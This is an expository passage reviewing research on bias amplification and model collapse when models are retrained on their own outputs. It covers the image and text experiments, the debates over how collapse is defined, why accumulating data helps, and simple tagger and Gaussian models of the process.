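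The bias even fell over time in some variations, where people labelled half the new pictures and the first model was weak because it had trained too briefly or on only 20,000 pictures. More data made later models more faithful, and this outweighed the feedback. The briefly trained models were also less accurate and more biased than the well-trained ones, so reducing bias doesn't always make a model less accurate, though it does when nurses and doctors are indistinguishable.

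In this experiment, a diffusion model generated the pictures, and a classifier with 98.5% accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 images provided the labels that stood in for human ones. The researchers repeated the test with real photos from another collection, CINIC-10, and found the same stable pattern.

The second experiment used imSitu, the image set in which Zhao and colleagues had found that models amplify gender skews in a single round of training. Taori and Hashimoto chose activities for which women were 60% to 80% of the people in the labels, and 70% on average. The first model already predicted women 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, the predicted share of women was 97% when the model labelled 80% of the new pictures, and 95% when it labelled half. For male-skewed activities, where women were 31% of the people, the predicted share fell below 10%.

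With a first-round error of 20 points, the theorem's tightest possible limit on total amplification is 40 points. The skew started at 70% and could rise only 30 points, so the limit offered no protection, and the model's predictions became almost all the same. Most of the amplification happened before any model outputs were fed back into training. The first model added 20 points, and the next 16 rounds together added 5 to 7, partly because so little room was left. Using fresh human labels for half of each batch barely helped, since the model exaggerated the skew even when trained on human labels alone.

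### Toxicity and repetition in text

In their text experiment, Taori and Hashimoto used Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of about 100,000 web sentences with varying levels of toxicity. They cut each sentence in two and trained GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, to complete the first half. They started with 20,000 human sentences. In each of 13 rounds, they added 1,000 human completions and 4,000 from the model, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-2 on the whole set.

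The experiment compared two ways of generating text. Nucleus sampling draws each token at random from the most likely candidates, which here together held 90% of the probability. Beam search tracks several partial sentences at once, here ten, and looks for the most probable completion overall, which is the text equivalent of always choosing the most likely label. The two bias statistics were the share of completions that a separate classifier called toxic and the number of quotation marks per completion, chosen because the repetitive outputs tended to contain many of them.

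| | Human text | Sampling, first and last model | Beam search, first and last model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic completions | 23% | 14.5%, 14.5% | 14.5%, 11.5% |
| Quotation marks per completion | 0.1 | 0.4, 0.6 | 2.5, 5.7 |

Toxicity fell. The first models' output was less toxic than the human text, and beam search widened the gap. By Taori and Hashimoto's measure this is still amplification, because the output moved further from the human data, although few people would object to a drop in toxicity.

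Repetition more than doubled under beam search and exceeded the theorem's limit. For 13 rounds of this size, the step-by-step formula gives a limit of roughly 4.5 excess quotation marks, about twice the first model's 2.3, but the measured excess was 5.6. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because beam search isn't guaranteed to be faithful, and its error may well be larger on later training sets than on the first.

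Feedback may not be the only cause of the rise. In a variation where the model wrote only 5% of each new batch, beam search still strongly amplified repetition, although the training text would average less than half a quotation mark per completion. Beam search may exaggerate even that small excess, or fine-tuning on more sentences may make its output more repetitive even without feedback. A run with growing data and no synthetic text would help separate the two explanations.

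Taori and Hashimoto also tried to make beam search behave like a sampler. If networks that fit every training example reproduce the proportions in their data, overfitting GPT-2 on purpose should help. They trained it for five times as many steps, until its loss on the training sentences fell from 3.5 to 0.4. The last model produced 0.8 quotation marks per completion instead of 5.7, and its toxicity stayed closer to the human level.

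Overfitting made the model considerably worse. Taori and Hashimoto report in the preprint that perplexity on unseen text rose from 32 to 599. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and a value of 32 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 32 equally likely tokens. A score for how well completions fit their prompts fell from 0.35 to 0.26, and the share of five-token sequences copied from the training data rose from 11% to 25%. Text sampled from the ordinary model had a fit score of 0.29, 2% copied sequences and a final value of 0.6 quotation marks, all better than the overfitted model's results. The overfitting result is therefore more useful as evidence for the theory than as a remedy.

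They also tested an existing remedy, which drops the completions the model was least confident about before retraining. Dropping 5% or 10% had little effect. Dropping 20% reduced the excess of quotation marks to 0.8, but toxicity drifted as far from the human level as it did without the remedy.

More recent models often keep a trait without strengthening it. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families traits such as mystical optimism or a tendency to give harmful advice. In each cycle, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on documents written by the previous cycle's model. The trait grew by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in only 12 of 270 runs, though this threshold would miss slow growth. Traits grew reliably when the researchers kept training the same model without resetting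 it, teaching it to prefer its own recent answers to the original model's. However, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, found that gender bias grew in a small Qwen model trained repeatedly on biographies it had written.

### Chains of models without fresh human data

Taori and Hashimoto added human labels in every round and kept the inputs fixed. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, removed both safeguards. They introduced the term "model-induced distribution shift" for any change in the data that earlier models cause and later models learn as the truth. The term covers a classifier's predictions being used as labels for later models, a generator's pictures being used as training data, and "disparity amplification", in which people a model serves badly stop using it and disappear from the data.

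The researchers first trained a small image generator on real pictures, along with classifiers that could label any picture by category and by social group. They then built three kinds of chain:

- **Classifiers only:** every classifier trains on pictures from the first generator, with labels from the classifier before it.
- **Generators with inherited labels:** each generator trains on the previous generator's pictures, and a classifier trains on the new pictures with labels from the previous classifier.
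- **Generators with a fixed labeller:** the pictures change in the same way, but the original classifier labels them every time.

They used four image sets. Two contained digits, handwritten in one and from house numbers in the other, which the researchers coloured red or green to represent two groups. The task was to tell low digits from high ones. One answer stood for a favourable decision, such as a loan, and green digits received it more often. The other two sets were CelebA, which contains celebrity photos with labels for "attractive", and FairFace, which contains faces with a roughly even mix of races and genders.

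They measured accuracy and two kinds of unfairness. Demographic parity difference is the gap between groups in how often they get the favourable prediction. Equalized odds difference is the larger of the gaps between groups in true positive rate and false positive rate. Both run from 0 to 1, where 0 means equal treatment.

In the classifier chains, accuracy on the digits fell by 10% to 15% over 40 generations, and both kinds of unfairness grew, each by about 0.2 on the house numbers. On FairFace, accuracy fell from 57% to chance within ten generations, and the equalized odds difference grew by 0.2. On CelebA, the classifiers performed close to chance from the start because the first generator's pictures already misrepresented the photos.

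Someone who trusted the current labels would not see this damage. When Wyllie and colleagues scored each classifier against the previous classifier's labels, accuracy was nearly 100% and the equalized odds difference was close to zero. The decline appeared only in comparison with the original data.

The generator chains failed faster. Their pictures stopped being useful for training classifiers by generation 15 for the handwritten digits, generation 5 for the house numbers, and somewhere between generations 1 and 5 for the faces. Men were 42% of the people in the original CelebA photos and eventually 0% of those in the generated ones, so even a large group can disappear. However, this count came from a classifier trained on real photos, which may be less reliable on badly degraded pictures.

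Which group or category takes over is hard to predict. The handwritten digits merged into a shape like an 8 and the house numbers into a 3, so high digits came to dominate one chain and low digits the other. The balance of groups in FairFace held while the pictures deteriorated. Wyllie and colleagues chose which digits and faces counted as favoured after seeing where the chains ended up, so their results show that a chain can drift towards one group, but not that it tends to drift towards the group society already favours.

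On the digit sets, classifiers with inherited labels ended up 10 to 20 points more accurate than those with a fixed labeller. Each inherited set of labels had adapted a little to the deteriorating pictures, while the fixed labeller was labelling pictures unlike any it had trained on. But the classifiers with inherited labels were also much less fair. Their equalized odds difference was as much as 0.6 higher on the handwritten digits, because they learned to give the favourable answer only to green ones. The classifiers with a fixed labeller eventually gave every digit the favourable answer, which made them useless but brought their equalized odds difference to zero, a perfect fairness score.

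In most of these chains, each model trained only on synthetic data from the model immediately before it. This is close to replacement with no new human data, where Taori and Hashimoto's simple formula sets no limit. Accuracy and fairness declined much less when half of the training data was real. But in one test with the handwritten digits, accuracy declined even though every generator trained on the original pictures, because the classifiers inherited their labels.

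### Balancing each training batch

Wyllie and colleagues propose a correction called STAR, based on Davis, Williams and Yang's approach of "algorithmic reparation", which means using models to redress past discrimination instead of reproducing data that reflects it. STAR balances each small batch of pictures that a model trains on. For a batch of 128 CelebA pictures, it draws 160, labels each by group and category, and tries to include 32 of each of the four combinations, such as men labelled attractive. If a combination runs short, it fills the remaining places at random.

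In the classifier chains, STAR clearly reduced unfairness on three of the four image sets. It failed on FairFace because it can only sample from the images the generator makes, and the first generator produced too few usable pictures of non-white people.

Balancing also conflicts with some fairness measures. On the handwritten digits, demographic parity kept improving with STAR, but the equalized odds difference began to worsen after generation 15. Equalized odds is based on errors against the original labels, which favoured green digits, so a model that gives red and green digits the favourable answer equally often will have some of its answers marked wrong.

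In the generator chains, applying STAR to the generators usually worked better than applying it to the classifiers. It kept more of the smaller groups in the pictures but lowered accuracy somewhat, and it couldn't stop the deterioration. On the house numbers, the groups were better balanced, but the classifiers were still less fair than when the researchers applied STAR to them directly. Sampling the same rare pictures more often also exposes them to more rounds of mislabelling and copying, so STAR can speed up the loss of quality in the groups it is meant to protect.

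## Model collapse: losing variety and accuracy over generations

In Wyllie and colleagues' generator chains, the pictures themselves deteriorated until a classifier could learn nothing useful from them. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues call this kind of decline model collapse, a term from their 2023 preprint. Their 2024 paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, divides it into two stages. In early collapse, a model starts to lose the tail of the distribution. A language model might stop using rare words and names while its ordinary sentences still look normal. In late collapse, the model's output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

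A bias statistic measures one chosen skew, whereas collapse can affect any part of the distribution. To find out whether collapse happens and how fast, researchers have to decide what to measure, and they have often disagreed about that.

### Where the errors come from

Shumailov and colleagues identify three kinds of error that build up over generations. The main one is sampling error. Suppose a word occurs once in a large corpus, and a model learns the frequency of every word perfectly. If the model then writes a corpus of the same length, the word has a 37% chance of not appearing in it. A model trained only on that second corpus can't recover the word.

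*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) calculates how fast words disappear under replacement. By its formula, a word that occurs once in the original corpus has about a 16% chance of surviving ten generations. A word that occurs ten times has an 82% chance, and one that occurs a hundred times is almost certain to survive. If the process continued forever, only one word would remain, but common words last a very long time.

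Another error occurs when the class of models is too limited to represent the data. For example, a single bell curve can't represent data with two separate humps, however many examples there are. On its own, this error arises only in the first generation, because later models can represent data produced by a model of the same kind. The remaining error comes from training methods that fail to find the best available model even with unlimited data.

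Errors can also enter when a model generates output. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The last steps are numerically unstable, so developers stop slightly early, which leaves a trace of noise. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, proved that this trace alone makes the output drift over generations, even if each model learns perfectly and a fixed share of its training data is new real data. The output approaches a mixture of increasingly blurred copies of the original distribution, and fine structure fades faster than broad structure. If developers stop a little later with each generation, so that the leftover noise shrinks towards zero, the blurring no longer compounds.

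### The OPT-125M experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested language models with OPT-125M, a small model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on that kind of text from 115 to 34. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens for each block. This produced a synthetic dataset as large as the original, on which they trained the next model. They repeated the procedure for nine generations and ran the whole experiment five times.

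In the main version, no original data remained after the first generation. The article describes the damage as a loss "from 20 to 28 perplexity points" but doesn't explain how the 20 relates to the 34. A rise from 20 to 28 would be a 40% increase. That fits with how *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) interprets the curves in the 2023 preprint, as showing perplexity rise, fall slightly, and level off 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

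In the other version, each new training set included a random 10% of the original data, and the models trained for ten passes through the data instead of five. Performance then declined only slightly.

Over the generations, more of the text consisted of sequences to which the first model assigned a high probability. But a growing minority of sequences were ones the first model would almost never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

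The decoding method probably contributed to the decline. The models generated text with five-way beam search, which amplified repetition in Taori and Hashimoto's text experiment. To check whether repetition explained the decline, Shumailov and colleagues penalised repeated phrases, and perplexity doubled. But the penalty also distorts the output, because it pushes the model towards less likely wording. Sampling tokens at random according to the model's probabilities would better test how much damage comes from retraining alone.

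### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

Sampling error is easiest to study in a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, which is completely described by its mean (its centre) and variance (a measure of its spread). The first round uses *n* = 100 values drawn from the original curve to estimate its mean and variance, which define a fitted curve. Each later round draws 100 new values from the latest fitted curve, discards the old values, and estimates the mean and variance again. This is replacement with no human data after the first round.

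If μₖ and σₖ² are the mean and variance in generation *k*, the next generation has

μₖ₊₁ = μₖ + a random step with variance σₖ²/*n*

σₖ₊₁² = σₖ² × a random factor that averages 1.

The mean drifts randomly and is as likely to move up as down in each generation. The variance stays at its original value σ² on average, so each generation adds σ²/*n* to the expected squared drift, which reaches *k*σ²/*n* after *k* generations. With *n* = 100 values per generation, the expected squared drift equals the original variance after 100 generations.

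The variance usually shrinks, even though the random factor averages 1. With 100 values, a typical factor is about 14% above or below 1. A 14% rise and a 14% fall multiply to 1.14 × 0.86 = 0.98, a loss of 2% over two generations. On average, the logarithm of the variance falls by about 1/*n* per generation, so the typical variance halves about every *n* × ln 2 generations, which is 69 when *n* is 100.

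| Generation | Typical variance | Average variance | Average squared drift of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 1 | 2 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 1 | 5 |

All figures are multiples of the original variance. The average variance stays at 1 because the variance grows enormously in a few runs, which offsets the many runs where it almost vanishes.

The wandering mean and the shrinking variance are separate effects. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) describes two simpler cases in which only one of them occurs. If the variance is known and only the mean is estimated, the mean drifts without limit but the output keeps all its variety. If the mean is known and only the variance is estimated, the curve stays centred in the right place while its variety disappears.

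Xu and colleagues simulated the case with a known mean 10,000 times with *n* = 100. By generation 100, about 10% of the runs had lost at least 95% of their variance, and by generation 500, over 70% had. The average squared error of the variance exceeded 12,000 at generation 500 because the variance grew in rare runs, in one case to more than 10,000 times its original value. The average error alone doesn't show that most runs had lost nearly all their variance. Developers train one sequence of models, so Xu and colleagues argue that the likely outcome matters more to them than the average over many hypothetical sequences.

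The two effects interact when both the mean and the variance have to be estimated. As the variance shrinks, the mean changes less with each generation and eventually settles. In 25 simulated runs by Suresh and colleagues, the mean settled at a different value each time.

Shumailov and colleagues proved a theorem about this process that combines the two effects. They measured the distance between the fitted curve and the original with the Wasserstein distance, whose square for two bell curves is (μₖ − μ₀)² + (σₖ − σ₀)². The theorem states that the average squared distance grows without limit and that the variance falls to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the wandering mean causes this growth, rather than the lost variance, because the spread term (σₖ − σ₀)² can never average more than twice the original variance.

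Both effects slow down in proportion to the sample size. With a million values per generation, the typical variance takes about 690,000 generations to halve. So sampling error alone would hardly change the overall spread of a large dataset in any realistic number of generations, though it would start removing the rarest items immediately. When a large model deteriorates within ten generations, imperfect training or the decoding method is a more likely cause.

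### Eight definitions

A bell curve model that estimates only the mean gets worse without limit but loses no variety, so whether it has collapsed depends on how collapse is defined. Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions, many only implied, which they sort into three families.

| What the researcher looks at | What counts as collapse |
|---|---|
| Error on real data | The error rises catastrophically |
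| | The error rises at all |
| | The error grows without limit over generations |
| Shape of the distribution | The variance shrinks towards zero |
| | Separate clusters in the data vanish or blend together |
| | The tail disappears |
| | The model produces things that the real data never contained |
| Value of more data | The scaling law changes |

A scaling law describes how a model's error falls as its training data grows. If synthetic data changes the law, each additional batch of data may improve the model less than it used to. According to Gerstgrasser and colleagues, whose experiments are described below, Dohmatob and colleagues found that no quantity of purely synthetic data can restore the original scaling law if that data lacks the tail of the real distribution.

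Schaeffer and colleagues use the OPT-125M experiment to show how much the choice of definition matters. The error levelled off rather than growing without limit, and they judge that the results show neither blended clusters nor a lost tail. But the model did write sequences that the original model would never have produced, so it collapsed by that definition. Their judgment about the tail is debatable, because the generated text concentrated on likely sequences, as one would expect if the model were losing the unlikely ones.

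Two research teams drew opposite conclusions from the same graph. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2023), Alemohammad and colleagues repeatedly trained StyleGAN2, an image generator, on photos of faces. In one version, they kept the original photos and added each generation's synthetic faces to the training set. They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is lower when they match better. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the score doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off.

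Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that keeping a fixed set of real photos "only delays the inevitable degradation". Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, looked at the same curve and concluded that accumulation avoids collapse. Alemohammad's team counted any increase in error as collapse, while Gerstgrasser's team counted only an increase without limit. The error doubles and then levels off, so it counts as collapse only under the first definition. The word "inevitable" overstates the result because the degradation stops, but a generator with twice the original error is still noticeably worse, which matters to developers under either definition.

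### Why keeping the old data helps

Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacement with accumulation. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a dataset of the same size, which either replaced the previous data or was added to it. They measured each model's loss (the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better) on held-out stories.

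| Model | First generation | Fourth, accumulation | Fourth, replacement | Tenth, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, generating at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | Not run |

The small GPT-2's perplexity tripled in ten generations under replacement, from about 6 to 18, but fell slightly under accumulation. Part of the improvement probably came from the larger training set, which also gave each model more training steps. The researchers therefore tried replacement with synthetic datasets that grew just as fast. The loss still rose, to 2.18 in the fourth generation, so the extra data alone can't explain why accumulation worked.

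The temperature made an even bigger difference. At 0.3, the model strongly favours likely tokens, and the loss under replacement rose far more than with ordinary sampling. Both cases used the same number of synthetic examples, so a narrow decoding rule can raise the loss much more than sampling error does. Accumulation kept the loss low even at this temperature.

This experiment provides limited evidence about human text because OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, the dataset it used as "real" data. The stories have a small vocabulary and simple plots, so they had a smaller tail of rare content to lose than a web scrape would.

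The same team also tested models that generate the shapes of drug molecules and models that generate faces. With molecules, replacement caused most of its damage in the first synthetic generation, and accumulation kept the error roughly constant. With faces, replacement eventually produced the same face over and over. Accumulation preserved much more variety, though the error still rose slowly.

A simple calculation explains the benefit of accumulation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship between inputs and an output. Each generation labels the same inputs with the previous model's predictions plus random noise. Under replacement, every generation adds the full effect of its new noise, so the *n*th model has *n* times the first model's error. Under accumulation, the *i*th batch is only 1/*i* of the training set when it arrives. Its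 effect on the fitted line shrinks by the same factor, and its effect on the squared error shrinks by 1/*i*². The total is

first model's error × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²),

and this sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's.

| Next training set | Tenth model | Hundredth model | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 10 | 100 | None |
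| Replacement with growing synthetic sets | 2.9 | 5.2 | None |
| Accumulation | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.645 |

Replacement can also stay under control if the synthetic sets grow fast enough. Xu and colleagues show that the sets must grow faster than linearly with the generation number if the method has no systematic error, and faster than the square of the generation number if it has a systematic error that shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The growing sets in the table grow only linearly, which is slightly too slow.

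The limit of π²/6 under accumulation depends on the new errors being random, so that they partly cancel. If every model also made the same small error in the same direction, the regression formula would add those errors up as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows slowly but has no limit. Keeping the old data would therefore slow the damage from a systematic error but not cap it. Taori and Hashimoto's step-by-step formula allows the same slow growth in bias when data accumulates without new human data.

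Because linear regression is far simpler than a language model, critics questioned whether the result would hold for other models. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, extended it to a large family of standard statistical models, including logistic regression, which predicts categories. They found that these models all behave like linear regression in the right coordinates when datasets are large. Their proof makes three assumptions, none of which web text fits exactly: the inputs come from a known distribution that never changes, each generation adds the same amount of data, and the estimates have no systematic error in large samples.

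In 2025, Barzilai and Shamir proved a similar guarantee for maximum likelihood, which chooses the model that makes the training data most probable. The guarantee requires regularity conditions on the family of models, much like those in textbook proofs that maximum likelihood works. They also proved that accumulating data is not enough without some such conditions. In their examples, maximum likelihood works well on real data alone but collapses quickly in the loop, even though the original data stays in the training set.

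### Networks of models

These results describe a single line of models, but a web scrape contains the output of many. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* analysed linear regression in a setting where every model learns from all the others. According to Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), it found that the models performed better but became more similar. Their paper, *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, extends the analysis to any pattern of connections between models.

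Wu and colleagues draw models as points, with an arrow from one model to another if the second trains on the first's output. Human data sources and models that no longer update are points with no incoming arrows, and they are stable because their output distributions never change. In this theory, a model collapses if its error becomes much larger than it would be after training on the same amount of human data.

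Their main example has six points:

- Models 1 and 2 are stable sources.
- Model 3 trains on the output of both, and doesn't collapse.
- Model 6 trains only on the output of model 3, and doesn't collapse either.
- Model 4 trains only on its own output, and collapses.
- Model 5 trains on the output of models 2 and 4, and collapses as well.

Model 6 is never trained directly on data from a stable source, but model 3 repeatedly is, so its errors don't build up. Model 5 gets data directly from a stable source but still fails, because it also learns from model 4, whose errors keep growing. Under the theory, the models at risk are those with no path back to stable data and all models that learn from them, directly or through others.

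Most commercial models probably have such a route, since their developers train them on at least some human data. But the theory assumes that each model's share of data from each source is fixed. Its results are also for regression and similar estimation methods, so the line between safety and collapse may be less sharp for large neural networks.

### How realistic is the popular forecast?

News coverage often presents model collapse as the likely fate of AI. Science News' *Here’s why turning to AI to train future AIs* reported researchers' warning that unchecked training on synthetic content "could be disastrous", though it added that the models wouldn't simply stop working. Some academic writing is just as pessimistic. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) states that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, that even a small synthetic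 share can induce it, and that recovery is "nearly impossible".

Schaeffer and colleagues object that the most alarming results come from replacing earlier data with the latest model's output. In practice, the earlier data remains available, and developers don't train each model only on the last one's output. They also use more data each time. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Filters and the quality of synthetic text have also improved. Under these conditions, Schaeffer and colleagues don't expect error to rise catastrophically or without limit.

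They also consider how long total collapse would take. In the simplest model, where each generation copies the frequencies in a finite sample, the expected number of generations before only one outcome remains is proportional to the sample size times the variety of the original data. For a dataset as large as the public web, they calculate that people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse. This calculation addresses the fear of total collapse from sampling error, but it doesn't cover narrow decoding or imperfect training, which caused damage within ten generations in the experiments above.

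Accumulation isn't a perfect description of practice either. A developer with a limited computing budget may train on a sample of everything collected so far, so the original human data takes up less and less of each training set. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the error seems to stabilise in experiments of this kind, but in early 2025 no theory explained why. Some of the guarantees for accumulation also assume that the amount of synthetic data added per generation doesn't keep increasing. That may not hold for the web, where Visokay and colleagues found that the AI share has been rising faster since early 2025 than before. (How stable a loop becomes when fresh human data keeps arriving is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

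The strongest practical evidence against the popular forecast of model collapse is that models in 2026 are far more capable than those in 2022, even though about 24% of crawled web pages now contain AI text. If a modest share of synthetic text in a web scrape were enough to ruin a model, developers would have noticed by now.

Smaller effects are harder to judge. Over the same years, developers used more computing power, collected more data, filtered it better and added longer training stages after pre-training. Any of these could hide a loss caused by synthetic text. To measure that loss, someone would have to train the same model on two otherwise identical scrapes, one with AI text and one without. Some developers also remove AI text from their pre-training data, as Microsoft did for MAI-Thinking-1, so the success of their models is partly evidence that filtering works. Few generations of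 large models have appeared since ChatGPT's release, and the theory mostly concerns what happens after many.

### Losing rare cases while the average holds up

Average performance can also improve while performance on rare cases gets worse, because rare cases count for little in an average. Schaeffer and colleagues reject the catastrophic forecast but still expect real tail data and some clusters to disappear. They consider this a serious problem and say nobody yet knows how much will be lost or how quickly.

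In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment with faces, the faces generated under accumulation still varied in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories. The model could still reproduce glasses accurately when the researchers gave it a photo of someone wearing them. An error score based on reproducing real photos would therefore understate the loss of variety in the generated faces, which are what enter the next training set.

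Counting rare cases may not reveal the loss either. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained image generators for six rounds on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing and accessories in which they made bags rare. Each training set mixed fresh real examples with the previous model's output, some of which had random noise added. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had caused the classifier to label pictures of other items as bags, which kept the count up, and had made the pictures of actual bags look less typical.

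Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict such losses without running the whole loop. They trained many models for a single generation on sets with different numbers of rare examples and recorded how often each model produced rare examples. From these results they calculated how the number of rare examples would probably change over six rounds. They defined failure as the typical rare examples falling below half their original share. In tests on simple two-dimensional data, the average error in the predicted probability of failure was 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points for nine of the ten types of model.

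The average error was 16.4 points for the tenth, a standard version of the diffusion method DDIM. Its behaviour changed between generations, so its response in one did not reliably predict its response in later ones. The main experiments also used only 128 examples per generation, which makes chance losses far more likely than in a web-scale dataset. A developer of a large model could borrow the approach, but would first have to check that the model responds similarly to its training data in each generation.

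## Can either failure happen without the other?

Either failure can happen without the other under some definitions of collapse, but not all. Experiments with real models rarely separate the two cleanly, because sampling error, imperfect training and the decoding rule all act at once. It is easier to construct cases in which only one thing can go wrong.

### Collapse without amplification on average

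Suppose each tagger learns the exact share of "nurse" in its training labels, then labels 100 new pictures by drawing "nurse" at random with that probability. The first tagger learns from human labels, two-thirds of which are "nurse". Each later tagger learns only from the previous tagger's 100 labels, with no new human data. Because each tagger learns the share exactly, the only error comes from random sampling.

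On average, the share doesn't change from one generation to the next. If one batch happens to contain 72 nurses, the next will contain 72 on average. But nothing pulls the share back towards two-thirds, so chance differences build up. Across many such chains, the share typically differs from two-thirds by 5 percentage points after one generation, 15 after ten and 33 after 69.

Eventually a batch contains only one label, and no later tagger can produce the other. Shumailov and colleagues prove that this happens in every chain of this kind, and that the probability of ending on a given label equals its original share. Two-thirds of the chains therefore end with all nurses and one-third with all doctors. Chains take about 127 generations on average to reach a single label.

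Population geneticists use the same mathematics, the Wright–Fisher model, to describe how chance removes gene variants from a small population. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, applies it to chains of models and measures diversity as the probability that two randomly drawn items differ. For two labels with shares *p* and 1 − *p*, that is 2*p*(1 − *p*), or 0.44 at the start of this example. With *n* labels per generation, the expected diversity after *t* generations is

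starting diversity × (1 − 1/*n*)ᵗ.

When *n* is 100, it halves in about 69 generations. Keeping part of the archive slows the loss. Replacing only 50 of the 100 labels each generation doubles the halving time to about 138 generations, according to a formula in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026).

This is collapse if "collapse" means that variety shrinks to zero or that the tail disappears. If it means that error grows without limit, the answer depends on how error is measured. The squared error in the nurses' share can't exceed a fixed maximum, but perplexity on human labels becomes infinite once the tagger gives "doctor" a probability of zero.

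Average amplification is zero, because two-thirds of the chains gain 33 points and one-third lose 67. This agrees with Taori and Hashimoto's theorem, since the tagger's one-round error δ is zero. But in any one chain, every worker ends up with the same label, even though the tagger is faithful on average.

A single chain that ends with all nurses doesn't show that the training method favours nurses, because random sampling alone could produce the same result. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to rerun the loop with different random draws or use larger batches. With 10,000 labels per generation, random sampling takes about 6,900 generations to halve diversity, so a skew that still grows quickly must have another cause.

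The comparison with genes is less exact for image generators. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) points out that they work in a nearly continuous space of pixel combinations, so they never permanently lose an output the way a tagger loses a label. Instead, the spread of their outputs narrows, as in the shrinking bell curve.

### A growing skew with no loss of variety

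With two labels, a growing majority always reduces variety, because 2*p*(1 − *p*) falls as *p* moves away from one half. But the average of a quantity with many possible values can shift without reducing variety. Suppose we score news articles on a scale from left to right, and the scores of human articles form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each generation of models moves the average 0.1 to the right and leaves the standard deviation unchanged.

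After ten generations, the average has moved by one standard deviation, but the articles still differ from one another as much as before. This is amplification without collapse if collapse means that variance shrinks or separate clusters merge.

Other definitions of collapse give a different answer. Articles more than two standard deviations to the left of the human average made up 2.3% of the original data and now make up 0.13%. One tail of the human data is disappearing, even though the new curve also has tails. The error also grows without limit if the shift continues. Xu and colleagues would call this collapse, because they define collapse as a model's estimate being certain to end up a fixed distance from the truth.

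Fresh human data can stop the skew from growing without removing it. The exaggerating tagger described earlier, which raises the odds of "nurse" to the power 1.1, settles at 69.9% nurses when people supply half the new labels. The error remains, but both labels survive. This still counts as collapse under the loosest definition, which is any rise in error on real data. Under that definition, amplification always brings collapse if the first model matches the human distribution perfectly, because any later change in a bias statistic means that the distribution has changed, and a changed distribution fits human data less well.

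In practice, someone who tracks only overall variety could also miss a severe skew, because the skew can affect such a small part of the output. Information theorists measure variety in bits, and a choice between "nurse" and "doctor" with two-to-one odds carries 0.92 bits. At a perplexity of 32, each token carries about 5 bits, so a sentence of 20 tokens carries about 100. A model that always wrote "nurse" would lose less than 1% of the variety in such a sentence.

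### A steady push that ends in one label

Amplification can also cause collapse. Suppose the exaggerating tagger has unlimited labels in every generation and no fresh human data. Chance then plays no role, so every run gives the same result.

| Generation | Perfect sampler, 100 labels: expected share of nurses | Its expected diversity | Exaggerating tagger, unlimited labels: share of nurses | Its diversity |
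|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 67% | 0.44 | 67% | 0.44 |
| 10 | 67% | 0.40 | 86% | 0.24 |
| 20 | 67% | 0.36 | 99% | 0.02 |
| 69 | 67% | 0.22 | 100% | 0.00 |

Both taggers end up using a single label, so both collapse if collapse means losing variety. The perfect sampler reaches that point by chance, and larger batches delay it. The exaggerating tagger increases the majority's share in each generation until only that label is left, and larger batches make no difference. It would have ended with all doctors if doctors had been the majority at the start.

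Real retraining loops combine the two failures. If the exaggerating tagger labels only 100 pictures per generation, chance can take the nurses' share below one half, and the tagger then exaggerates the doctors' majority instead. Under a standard approximation, about 7% of these chains end with all doctors, compared with a third for the perfect sampler and none for the exaggerating tagger with unlimited labels.

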